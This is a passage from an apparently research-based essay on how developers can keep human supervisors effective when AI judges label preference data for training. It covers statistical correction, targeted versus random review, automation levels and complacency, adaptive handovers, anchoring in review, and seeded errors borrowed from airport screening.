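Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the weighted version to comparisons between machine translation systems and tested it on six datasets. They show that, with the best weight and plenty of unchecked items, the share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. When two systems are compared, these scores are the differences between the systems on each text. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.3 saves 9%. The correlation in the example above is about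 0.8, so the method would save a little over 60%. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the automatic scores are badly biased. In practice, though, the developer has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, and Gao and colleagues warn that the standard intervals may be unreliable when samples are small and human scores take only a few values.

Some methods model the judge's errors directly. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a language model gives bad answers, such as unsafe ones, along with the share of bad answers the judge flags and the share of good answers it wrongly flags. They choose the values that make all the observed labels most probable, but keep the judge's two rates within a plausible range calculated from the human-labelled sample. This reduced the average squared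 error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered and similar methods. A version that divided items into bands by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, mostly when there were few human labels.

The restriction can introduce a small bias. Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes the judge's two rates at slightly wrong values, the bias remains however many labels are collected, and with enough labels the unrestricted method is more accurate. Their own method uses ranges that narrow as labels accumulate, which should limit the problem, but the proof does not cover ranges. By the same theory, if 2% of answers are bad, an error in how often the judge is assumed to flag good answers distorts the estimate 49 times as much as an equal error in how often it is assumed to catch bad ones. The Rogan-Gladen example failed for a similar reason, with a small error rate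 on the very large number of correct items outweighing everything else.

None of these methods removes the need for the random quota. The checked items have to represent the pool, and the judge must not have learned from their human labels. The Skywork pipeline, for instance, showed its human-labelled pairs to the AI judges as examples, so those pairs could not also have provided a fair test. A developer can avoid this problem by calculating the correction before adding the labels to the training material.

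The methods also correct the AI's labels only towards what people said, so any bias the supervisors share remains in the corrected estimate. They help least with estimating the judge's error rate on routine items, which the quota exists to measure. A judge's choice between two answers contains no information about whether that choice was wrong, so only its confidence can help to predict its errors, and on routine items its confidence is high throughout. If confidence had a correlation of 0.2 with actual errors, using it would reduce the number of human labels needed by just 4%.

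### The case for sending people the suspicious items

Many researchers would object that the quota wastes human effort. In the example, supervisors check 2,000 routine items to find 40 errors. If the judge were wrong on 30% of the disputed items, they could correct 600 labels by checking 2,000 of those instead.

Liu, Shi and Sun give a statistical reason for this preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information that a comparison adds to the reward model is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. It also depends on how much the two answers differ in the features the model uses. If two pairs differ equally in those features, a pair with p = 50% adds about 13 times as much information as one with p = 98%.

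The strongest experimental support comes from Xu and colleagues' RLTHF paper. They tested their method on HH-RLHF, a set of 161,000 comparisons between helpful or harmless answers from an assistant, and on TL;DR, a set of 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. An AI judge, either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-4o mini, first labels every pair. The researchers then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly the model's scores support their labels. The model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one for pairs at the top of the ranking, but below it for pairs at the bottom, which suggests that the judge mislabelled those.

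People label pairs near the bottom of this ranking. The method automatically reverses the AI labels on the very lowest pairs, on the assumption that they are wrong. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from higher up the ranking, except the more doubtful ones. The researchers repeat the cycle several times on a quarter of the data, then use the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset.

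People labeled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, and reward model accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. In TL;DR, they labeled 7%, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained language models on each set of labels and measured how often the models' answers beat those of a model without preference training.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
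|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI, plus human labels on random items | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did better than the same number of random human labels in every column, and better than human labelling of every pair. Each win rate comes from about 4,000 test items, so its margin of error is roughly 1.5 percentage points. The lead over full human labelling is modest relative to that margin, but the lead over random labelling on HH-RLHF is too large for the choice of test items to explain.

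### What the RLTHF comparison leaves open

The experiment took its "human" labels from existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and the researchers first reversed the 25% and 20% that a reward model disputed. This was reasonable, because the original labels were noisy and the method sends people exactly the items where noise does most damage. But the answers treated as correct were therefore ones that a reward model had found easy to learn, which probably helps a method that uses a reward model to find mistakes. Real supervisors would also face a steady run of hard pairs and would presumably make more errors than average on them. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided the win rates, so the table doesn't show which answers people would have preferred.

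The comparison with random labelling also does not isolate the effect of targeting. The random condition, which Xu and colleagues call a "strawman", only added human labels on random items to the AI labels. RLTHF also repeated the human labels, left out doubtful AI labels and relabelled the data with a trained model, and any of these steps could have raised the score. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, the researchers kept the targeted human labels but dropped the repetition and filtering. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. On TL;DR it had risen from 74.7% to 76.0%, compared with 83.7%. Targeting alone was therefore not enough to match the full method. A fair test of how to choose items would give random labels the same repetition and filtering, but the paper does not include one.

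Labeling random items probably improves the training data less than labeling suspicious ones. Correcting 40 errors among 2,000 labels can't do much for the data, so a developer who wants cleaner data should send people the suspicious items. The argument for also labeling a random share is that it measures what this targeting misses. That argument holds only if the targeting misses things that matter.

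RLTHF assumes that the AI judge is broadly right about easy items and that its mistakes conflict with the pattern the reward model learns from them. Scattered mistakes do conflict with that pattern, but the reward model learns a consistent bias and scores the resulting wrong labels highly. Those labels then appear at the top of the ranking, where people rarely look, and the next reward model trains on them again. The information formula has the same weakness, because in practice p comes from the model under training. When the model is confident but wrong, the formula assigns a low value to the label that would expose the mistake.

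Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the data, and would rewrite the judge's instructions if agreement were low. They found no such problem. For HH-RLHF, the sample would be at most about 160 pairs, and even a perfect result on that many is compatible with an error rate of nearly 2%. The check can reveal a judge that has misunderstood the task, but it would probably miss a fault that affects one routine item in a hundred. The second stage of the Skywork pipeline lacks even this check.

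But random labels only find such a fault, and someone then has to act on the finding. A developer who measures the judge's error rate every round but never changes the judge gains little from the quota. A supervisor who finds two odd items among 2,000 may search the other 98,000 for similar ones, and that search is a form of targeting.

### Splitting the budget

Developers can do both. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 items are disputed, and the judge is wrong on 30% of those and 2% of the other 95,000. The table shows what the supervisors' 2,000 labels would achieve with different splits, assuming that disagreements go to a reliable adjudicator.

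| Random routine items | Disputed items | Interval for the routine error rate | Chance of seeing a fault in 0.1% of routine items | Wrong labels corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | No estimate | 0% | 600 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 39% | 460 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.9% | 63% | 320 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.4% to 2.6% | 86% | 40 |

The first 500 random labels seem the most worthwhile. They mean giving up about 140 corrections, but they provide a rough estimate for routine items where there was none before. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 labels means giving up another 280 corrections and narrows the interval only a little, though it raises the chance of finding a rare fault.

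A simple average of the two kinds of label would overstate the error rate. If supervisors checked 1,000 items from each group, they would find 320 errors in 2,000 items, an apparent error rate of 16%. Weighting each group by its share of all items gives the true rate: 95% × 2% + 5% × 30% = 3.4%. This works if the supervisors draw at random within both groups. Shen and colleagues apply the same principle to confidence bands, and in most of their tests they gave more human labels to the bands where labels were less certain. A developer can favour doubtful items as heavily as it likes and still get an unbiased overall estimate, provided that every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

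The best split probably changes over time. When the developer replaces the judge or rewrites its principles, nobody knows how it will behave on routine items, so half the budget or more could reasonably go to random ones. Later a quarter may be enough, since four rounds of 500 random labels add up to 2,000. But pooling rounds assumes that the items stay similar, and in AI feedback they tend to change. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that training changes the answers a model produces, so a reward model that did well on the old answers may do badly on the new ones. The same applies to an AI judge. The random quota should therefore continue in every round, even after several good results.

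## The case for automating less and handing work back

A random quota shows the developer how often the judge errs, but supervisors also review many items with the judge's verdict already on the screen, and they may agree with it without checking. Designers of cockpits and control rooms have tried to prevent this in two ways. Graded automation permanently gives the machine a smaller part of the task. Adaptive automation lets the machine do most of the work but sometimes hands the task back to the person.

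### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described automation as a scale. At the top, the machine decides and acts alone. Lower down it picks an option but lets the person veto it, and lower still it only offers a list of options. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens added that a machine can help at four separate stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital system could automate diagnosis and leave treatment entirely to the doctor.

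The same idea applies to preference labels:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Nothing | Reads both answers and chooses |
| Critique only | Points out strengths and faults in both answers | Weighs the critique and chooses |
| Verdict afterwards | Chooses, but hides its choice at first | Chooses, sees the AI's choice and may reconsider |
| Veto | Chooses first, and its label stands by default | Accepts or overturns the label |
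| AI alone | Chooses | Does not see the item |

For the question about the South African president, a critique could point out that Jacob Zuma left office in 2018 and that the other answer advises checking a recent source. The supervisor would still have to decide how much each point matters. If the critique listed the faults of only one answer, it would in effect make that decision for the supervisor.

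The order of the middle levels is debatable. An AI that writes a critique does only part of the work, but it influences the supervisor before they choose. If the AI instead gives a verdict afterwards, it does the whole task but can't affect the supervisor's first label, so this arrangement is better for independent evidence. A critique helps more with long or technical answers, and AI-written notes brought a modest gain in the Skywork tests.

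Showing the verdict afterwards lets people correct their own slips, but it can also lead them to abandon correct labels. In the earlier example, supervisors disagreed with the judge on 232 of 2,000 items, and the judge was wrong on only 36 of those. Suppose that after seeing the verdict, supervisors gave way on 80% of the items where they were wrong and 50% of the items where the judge was wrong. Only about 57 disagreements would remain, which would save the adjudicator a lot of work, but half of the judge's detectable errors would no longer be among them. The developer should therefore keep the first label and use it to measure the judge.

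### More automation and worse failures

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested different levels of automation in a navigation task. An expert system helped people make decisions and then failed. People who had worked with more automation tended to understand the situation less well and to cope worse after the failure. Endsley and Kiris favoured intermediate levels, which keep the person involved in the decision.

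In a later paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while it worked, and that they recovered worse when it failed. When the machine chose between the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris's findings would suggest. Performance was worse when the person and the machine drew up the options together than when either did so alone. This is a reason to test AI critiques before relying on them, since help with part of a judgement can also get in the way.

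In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues did a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
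| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation thus went with better routine work, a lighter load and worse performance after a breakdown. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe this trade-off with a saying about trees, "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

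The meta-analysis gives better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly. The correlations therefore show how consistently performance fell, not how far. Of the nine experiments with a breakdown, five showed a loss, three showed almost no effect and one showed the opposite effect. All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

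Onnasch and colleagues also looked at six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that chooses an action. The correlation was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. This suggests showing supervisors a critique and withholding the verdict, which is a good hypothesis with very little data behind it. The published figures imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysis's authors had worked on both.

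A breakdown also differs from a wrong verdict because the person knows they have to take over when automation stops, whereas an AI judge can give a wrong label and keep running as usual. The awareness results come closer to this case because some of the experiments counted people who followed wrong advice, but these results are weaker. Five of the 11 experiments showed less awareness with more automation, four showed no effect and two showed more awareness.

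### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubt that the trade-off holds for experts doing realistic work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they re-examined four experiments in nuclear power plant simulators.

In a 2009 experiment, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when systems failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when crews had lost track of events and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined each one, they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. In a 1998 experiment, they tried to classify six scenarios by how much automation each contained. They counted the automatic devices, measured how long each was active and recorded how often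 people stepped in, but they could justify almost any classification by changing the formula.

The other two experiments, both from 2002, varied how much help a computer gave with plant procedures. In one of them, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on performance after failures, awareness or workload. It was a small study, and most of the participants were engineers working alone who did not have to use the computer's help. (A summary table in the same presentation describes them as licensed operators.)

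Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published the other experiment in full in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator at four degrees of automation. Awareness rose with more automation, and neither workload nor performance after failures changed as the trade-off predicts. The rise in awareness was borderline in the overall statistical test (p = 0.05). The large effect that Jamieson and Skraaning report comes from a separate test for a steady upward trend.

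Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, mainly because the computer helping the crews never failed. The failure was in the plant, where a valve did not close, and a computer that helps crews manage such faults could easily improve their response. They also argued that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, when it should have measured whether they knew their current values. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real loss. The operators' own ratings of how far out of the loop they had become did fit the trade-off.

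Jamieson and Skraaning answered the objection about awareness by noting that the same test had detected differences between scenarios in another experiment. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they also pointed out that only four experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students, and those four gave little support to the trade-off. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They added that several airlines had given up rigid levels of automation because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale.

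The objection that the computer never failed is decisive for AI feedback. A developer needs to know whether supervisors notice when the AI judge is wrong, and the experiment can't show this because the crews never received wrong help. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that a scale of levels is a poor substitute for testing the real task. The trade-off may also depend on the setting. Balfe and colleagues found in *Impact of Automation* that the highest level of automation in a complex control task brought the lowest workload and the most consistent performance, even when the operation was disrupted. They thought a middle level could provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

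### Ten minutes of manual work

Adaptive automation aims to keep the benefits of a high level of automation without its drawbacks. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) describes a common form in which the machine does less during routine work, so that the person keeps control, and more when demand rises. Supervisors of an AI judge instead have too little to do, because the judge already handles the demand. For them, the more relevant form interrupts their monitoring and makes them do the task themselves.

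An earlier experiment shows why this might be necessary. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simulated flight on a computer screen. The participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to catch any faults the computer missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the computer caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, the number alternated between 14 and 9.

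Both groups had detected faults well when they did everything by hand. With automation, people whose computer varied in reliability caught more than 80% of the faults it missed after the fourth block, while those whose computer was constant continued to miss many. Whether the constant computer missed two faults per block or seven made no significant difference. When the computer stopped catching faults near the end, the people used to constant reliability improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

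A judge that is wrong on 30% of disputed items may not keep its supervisors alert. People monitored a computer poorly even when it consistently missed 44% of faults.

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) then tested a remedy on the same kind of simulated flight. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard took over. Comparison groups left the gauges to the computer throughout.

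All the groups detected few of the computer's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had adaptive automation detected significantly more failures than before, even though the computer was monitoring the gauges again. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the gain would last a whole shift.

The scheduled handover provides better evidence because it included everyone, however well they monitored. People chosen for poor monitoring would probably have improved somewhat anyway, since part of their poor result was bad luck. The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Manual work may have reminded people what a fault looks like, or it may only have broken the monotony. The comparison groups had no interruption of any kind, so a rest break might have had some of the same benefit.

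Frequent handovers could also do harm if people perform badly each time they resume a task. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested for this in an experiment with another 24 young adults. The participants did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, left one to the computer for the next ten and then took it back, four times over. They showed no lasting drop in performance when they resumed manual control. While the computer did one task, they tended to do better on the other two, although this benefit faded with practice.

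### A meta-analysis with gaps

Later research on adaptive automation is encouraging but hard to assess. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. It reports results in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between conditions in units of standard deviation.

| Outcome | Benefit of adaptive automation | 95% interval |
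|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

A benefit of 0.30 means that the average person with adaptive automation would do better than about 62% of people without it. A gain of that size would be useful for supervisors, but it would not make a careless reviewer reliable.

These figures warrant caution. Johnson combined fixed automation and manual work into one comparison group, though only the comparison with fixed automation bears on whether a developer should hand work back. Johnson also promises statistics on how much the studies disagreed but does not report them, and does not list the 35 studies. The three intervals in the table have exactly the same width, which would be an odd coincidence since different sets of studies measured the outcomes. Many of the studies described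 gave people more help when they were busy, so they provide little evidence about making bored people more alert.

Johnson found that systems worked best when they responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and next best when they responded to events. Systems triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, though the paper gives no separate figures for the three types. One explanation is that people experience a performance trigger as a reprimand. Johnson cites experiments in which performance triggers sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety. A performance trigger did work in the 1996 experiment, so the evidence is mixed, but it favours a schedule over a performance trigger when the two would otherwise do equally well.

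None of the 35 studies measured whether adaptive automation preserves skill over the long term. Two tested people on manual work afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline. The case for handing work back therefore rests on keeping supervisors attentive, and they would still need regular practice to maintain their skills.

### Reviewing labels that an AI has filled in

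The best evidence on labelling concerns the veto level, where the AI's answer appears first. The main worry there is anchoring, which means relying too heavily on the first suggestion one sees. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the design of the review affects people's willingness to overrule the AI.

The researchers recruited 2,784 people online, and each reviewed ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figure beside each table came from an AI, but they had chosen the figures themselves and so knew which were wrong. They made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions mattered, and measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

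Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the correct ones. This small extra task made people accept more errors but reject fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement seems to have made people more reluctant to flag anything, without making them worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

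That reluctance would be easy to overlook in the example pipeline. Suppose supervisors review 2,000 routine items, 40 of which have wrong labels. Suppose they then become slightly more reluctant to object, wrongly flagging one percentage point fewer of the correct labels and missing one point more of the wrong ones. Accuracy would rise, because there would be about 20 fewer false alarms and less than one extra missed error. A manager who looked only at accuracy would therefore reward supervisors for objecting less, even though their job is to find errors.

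A developer can avoid giving supervisors an incentive to agree by making agreement and disagreement take equal work. If a supervisor must write a reason for overturning a verdict, they should also have to write one for accepting it. Alternatively, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the labels are right and another group correct the wrong ones.

Incentives and first impressions made little difference. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Nor did it matter whether the first three AI figures were right or wrong. What did matter was the type of error:

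- People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented figures.
- They caught about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.
- On one table, the AI's figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of people accepted it.

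Graded and adaptive automation can do little about the last two. A supervisor who doesn't know the rule will miss the error however attentive they are. An AI critique might help by stating the rule, but only if the AI has understood it.

People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had measured attitudes a week earlier for the 1,230 participants who completed both parts of the study. The link might reflect some other difference between sceptics and enthusiasts, so hiring sceptics is not a proven remedy. Still, the result suggests that a team made up only of people who build AI systems could be too lenient.

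Every participant in the experiment saw an AI figure, so it can't show how many errors people would have made without one, or how much of the problem was anchoring. The experiment was also short, with errors in four of the seven scored tables. Supervisors who check a judge for hours and encounter an error in one item out of fifty may behave differently.

Beck and colleagues describe a 2010 study of grammatical labelling in which errors were more systematic when a machine had labelled the text first than when people had labelled it alone. Systematic errors harm a reward model more than random ones. Labelling by machine first also inflates agreement between supervisors, because several people who see the same wrong suggestion may all accept it.

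### People write the criteria and the AI applies them

Another way to avoid anchoring is to change what people decide. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people who verify an AI's decisions tend to approve them, while people who score long answers without help get tired and inconsistent. She proposes instead that people write down what a good answer should contain and that the AI check whether each answer contains it.

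Her prototype works with "nuggets", single pieces of information that an answer should include or avoid. In her example, the task is to report on the effects of rising demand for avocados. A person reads some answers, highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico and types a short note about it. The AI turns the note into a question that it can check against other answers. The person can edit the question, and marks the nugget as essential, desirable or something to avoid.

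Before accepting a nugget, the person can see which answers the AI has matched to it, with quotations. If the wording is too narrow, the AI will miss answers that make the same point in other words. If it is too broad, nearly every answer will match and the nugget won't separate good answers from mediocre ones. After the AI has checked every answer, the person looks at the resulting ranking of systems and investigates anything surprising.

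Dietz does not let the AI propose what matters, which is what happens when a language model drafts a rubric. A developer can trace every criterion to something a person highlighted or wrote, and so can tell whether a strange result came from the criterion or the matching. Under this level of automation, the person decides what to value and the AI applies those decisions.

The paper describes a prototype but reports no trial with users, so it is unknown whether people make better judgements this way. The method also moves the monitoring problem to the AI's matching, which someone still has to check. That person may lose attention because the matching will usually be right. An answer can also have a serious fault that nobody thought to write a nugget about.

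The time it takes to write nuggets is another obstacle in a preference pipeline. Nuggets are efficient when many answers respond to the same question, because people write them once and reuse them. If the 100,000 comparisons in the example all had different prompts, and writing nuggets for each prompt took as long as labelling ten pairs, the team could cover only 200 prompts per round. A developer could reserve the method for a fixed set of test prompts, or have people write criteria for whole categories of prompt, which would take less time but be less exact.

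### A rule for the example pipeline

The evidence somewhat supports hiding verdicts until supervisors have chosen. But showing the verdict first is usually faster, and a developer who wants that speed for at least some items could use an adaptive rule as a compromise.

Suppose the ten supervisors divide their 2,000 labels as in the earlier example, with 500 random routine items and 1,500 disputed ones. Each supervisor then has 50 routine items to label blind and 150 disputed items to review with the judge's verdict on screen. If they finish all 200 in a seven-hour day, they spend about two minutes on each item.

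Under the rule, the software hides the verdict after every 15 disputed items and gives the supervisor five routine items to label blind. A supervisor would alternate between about half an hour of reviewing and ten minutes of labelling. Each labelling period is as long as the handover in the 1996 experiment, and each reviewing period is shorter than the 40 minutes that followed that handover. The rule requires no extra labels, because supervisors already have to label the random quota blind, and it only spreads that work through the day.

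For one round after any change to the judge or its principles, the blocks change to ten disputed and ten routine items, so the random quota makes up half the labels.

A trigger based on each supervisor's performance would be harder to run. At an error rate of 2%, 50 routine items contain one wrong label on average, and more than a third of supervisors would see none. Disputed items contain more errors, but nobody knows which labels are wrong until someone has adjudicated them. The developer would therefore have to plant items with known errors to measure performance.

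The rule has several risks. If supervisors know exactly when the blind items will come, they may put less effort into the reviews between them. To prevent this, the software could vary the length of each review block at random between 10 and 20 items, keeping the average at 15. Supervisors may also lose track of which mode they are in, so the screen should show clearly whether the AI has already chosen. They may also dislike the switch, since Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone.

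This arrangement also differs from the 1996 experiment, in which participants took back the task they had been monitoring. These supervisors would review disputed items but label routine ones. If the participants benefited from being reminded what faults look like, routine items may contain too few faults to help. Having supervisors label some disputed items blind, instead of reviewing them, would match the experiment more closely but slow the work.

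The developer can test the rule without much disruption. In one round, five supervisors follow it while the other five label all 50 routine items in the morning and review disputed items for the rest of the day. In the next round they swap. An adjudicator who does not know who worked under which arrangement then checks the disputed items, including those where the supervisor accepted the verdict. Two rounds would include about 900 wrong verdicts, or 450 under each arrangement. If supervisors missed 30% of them under the ordinary arrangement and 20% under the rule, the ten-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of roughly six points, or somewhat more if supervisors vary a lot. Detecting a much smaller benefit would take more rounds, and two rounds would already give the adjudicator 3,000 items to check.

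## The case for testing supervisors with seeded errors

A supervisor who reviews 200 routine items with the judge's verdict on screen will meet about four wrong labels. That is too few to keep most people expecting another, or to show whether the supervisor would notice it. A developer can raise the number by placing labels it knows to be wrong among the real ones. Airports have used the same idea for more than twenty years, adding X-ray pictures of guns and bombs to the images that screeners check. Their experience suggests that seeded errors are more useful for testing people than for improving their performance.

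### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for a tool among overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to a later paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

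Signal detection theory separates two reasons for a miss. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a wrong label from a right one. The criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before calling a label wrong. The theory assumes that every label arouses some suspicion, that wrong labels arouse more on average, and that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of label, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between them:

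hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The table shows how supervisors with a d′ of 2 would handle 2,000 routine items, 40 of them wrong.

| Criterion | Errors caught, of 40 | Correct labels wrongly flagged, of 1,960 | Mistakes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 311 | 317 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 131 | 143 |
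| 1 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 1.95 | 7 | 3 | 36 |

All four rows describe equally able people. The last row has the fewest mistakes, so supervisors who simply want to be right as often as possible should approve nearly everything and miss 33 of the 40 errors. The prevalence effect is therefore not always carelessness. It becomes a problem when a miss costs more than a false alarm. The best criterion is

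c = (1/d′) × ln[(share of correct labels × cost of a false alarm) / (share of wrong labels × cost of a miss)]

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion in the example drops from 1.95 to about 0.8, and supervisors catch 23 errors instead of 7.

In experiments, people searching for rare targets need more evidence before they report one (a higher criterion), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity) stays about the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets, mostly in 2% to 5% of displays, and searches with targets in about half. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). The difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which is compatible with zero. The size of the criterion shift is probably an overestimate,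 because the smallest studies reported the largest shifts and the team could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons, but its direction is hardly in doubt. Supervisors who overlook rare errors may therefore still be able to recognise them, in which case more practice at labelling would not help them much.

Feedback can make the shift larger. When experimenters told people after every display whether they had been right, the criterion rose by almost one standard deviation more than it did without feedback, though the interval around that figure is wide. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from constantly being told that nothing was there. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start to count milder cases as members of the rare category. Supervisors rarely learn whether they were right about a routine item,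 so laboratory results may exaggerate their problem. A developer could make the problem worse by telling them after each approval that the label was correct.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

In 2007 Wolfe and a larger team tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one raised the detection of rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. People searched for guns and knives, which were rare, and got no feedback. Partway through, they did a short burst of searches in which half the images contained a weapon. After each answer in the burst, the image stayed on the screen with any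 weapon circled and a message about whether they had found it. When they returned to the ordinary images, they kept responding as if weapons were more common than they were.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the extra searches have to come in a burst. They had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. Half the students also did a burst of 50 searches with feedback, in which every second display had a T. The other half saw 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all with a T and feedback. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did in a block without extra displays, and neither method was clearly better. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, unlike in the 2007 result, perhaps because an L is hard to mistake for a T. With so few false alarms, the team could not calculate the criterion or sensitivity in the usual way.

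The next experiment suggests that seeded errors may help supervisors find only the kinds of error that are seeded. Students looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the extra displays, which may explain this result. Overall, they failed to look at the target in 12.5% of the displays that had one, down from 17.8%.

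In the fourth experiment, half the students got no feedback on the extra displays. The benefit did not depend significantly on feedback, which suggests that seeing targets more often matters more than getting feedback on them. But for the letter that seldom appeared in the extra displays, only the group with feedback improved, and only slightly.

A team that seeds only false dates should therefore expect its supervisors to catch more false dates but no more broken code. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data consistent with this from an airport-screening game, in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, which could explain some of the gap. But if the rarity of each kind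 of error matters, raising the overall share of errors will not help supervisors catch an unusual kind.

### How airports seed threats

The airport system, threat image projection or TIP, works in five steps in cabin baggage screening:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other threats, often showing the same object from several angles.
2. As passengers' bags pass through the machine, software projects a threat at a random position into 1% to 4% of the images.
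3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. The screener at once sees a message if the threat was fictional, if a fictional threat went unnoticed, or if the alarm was for something else.
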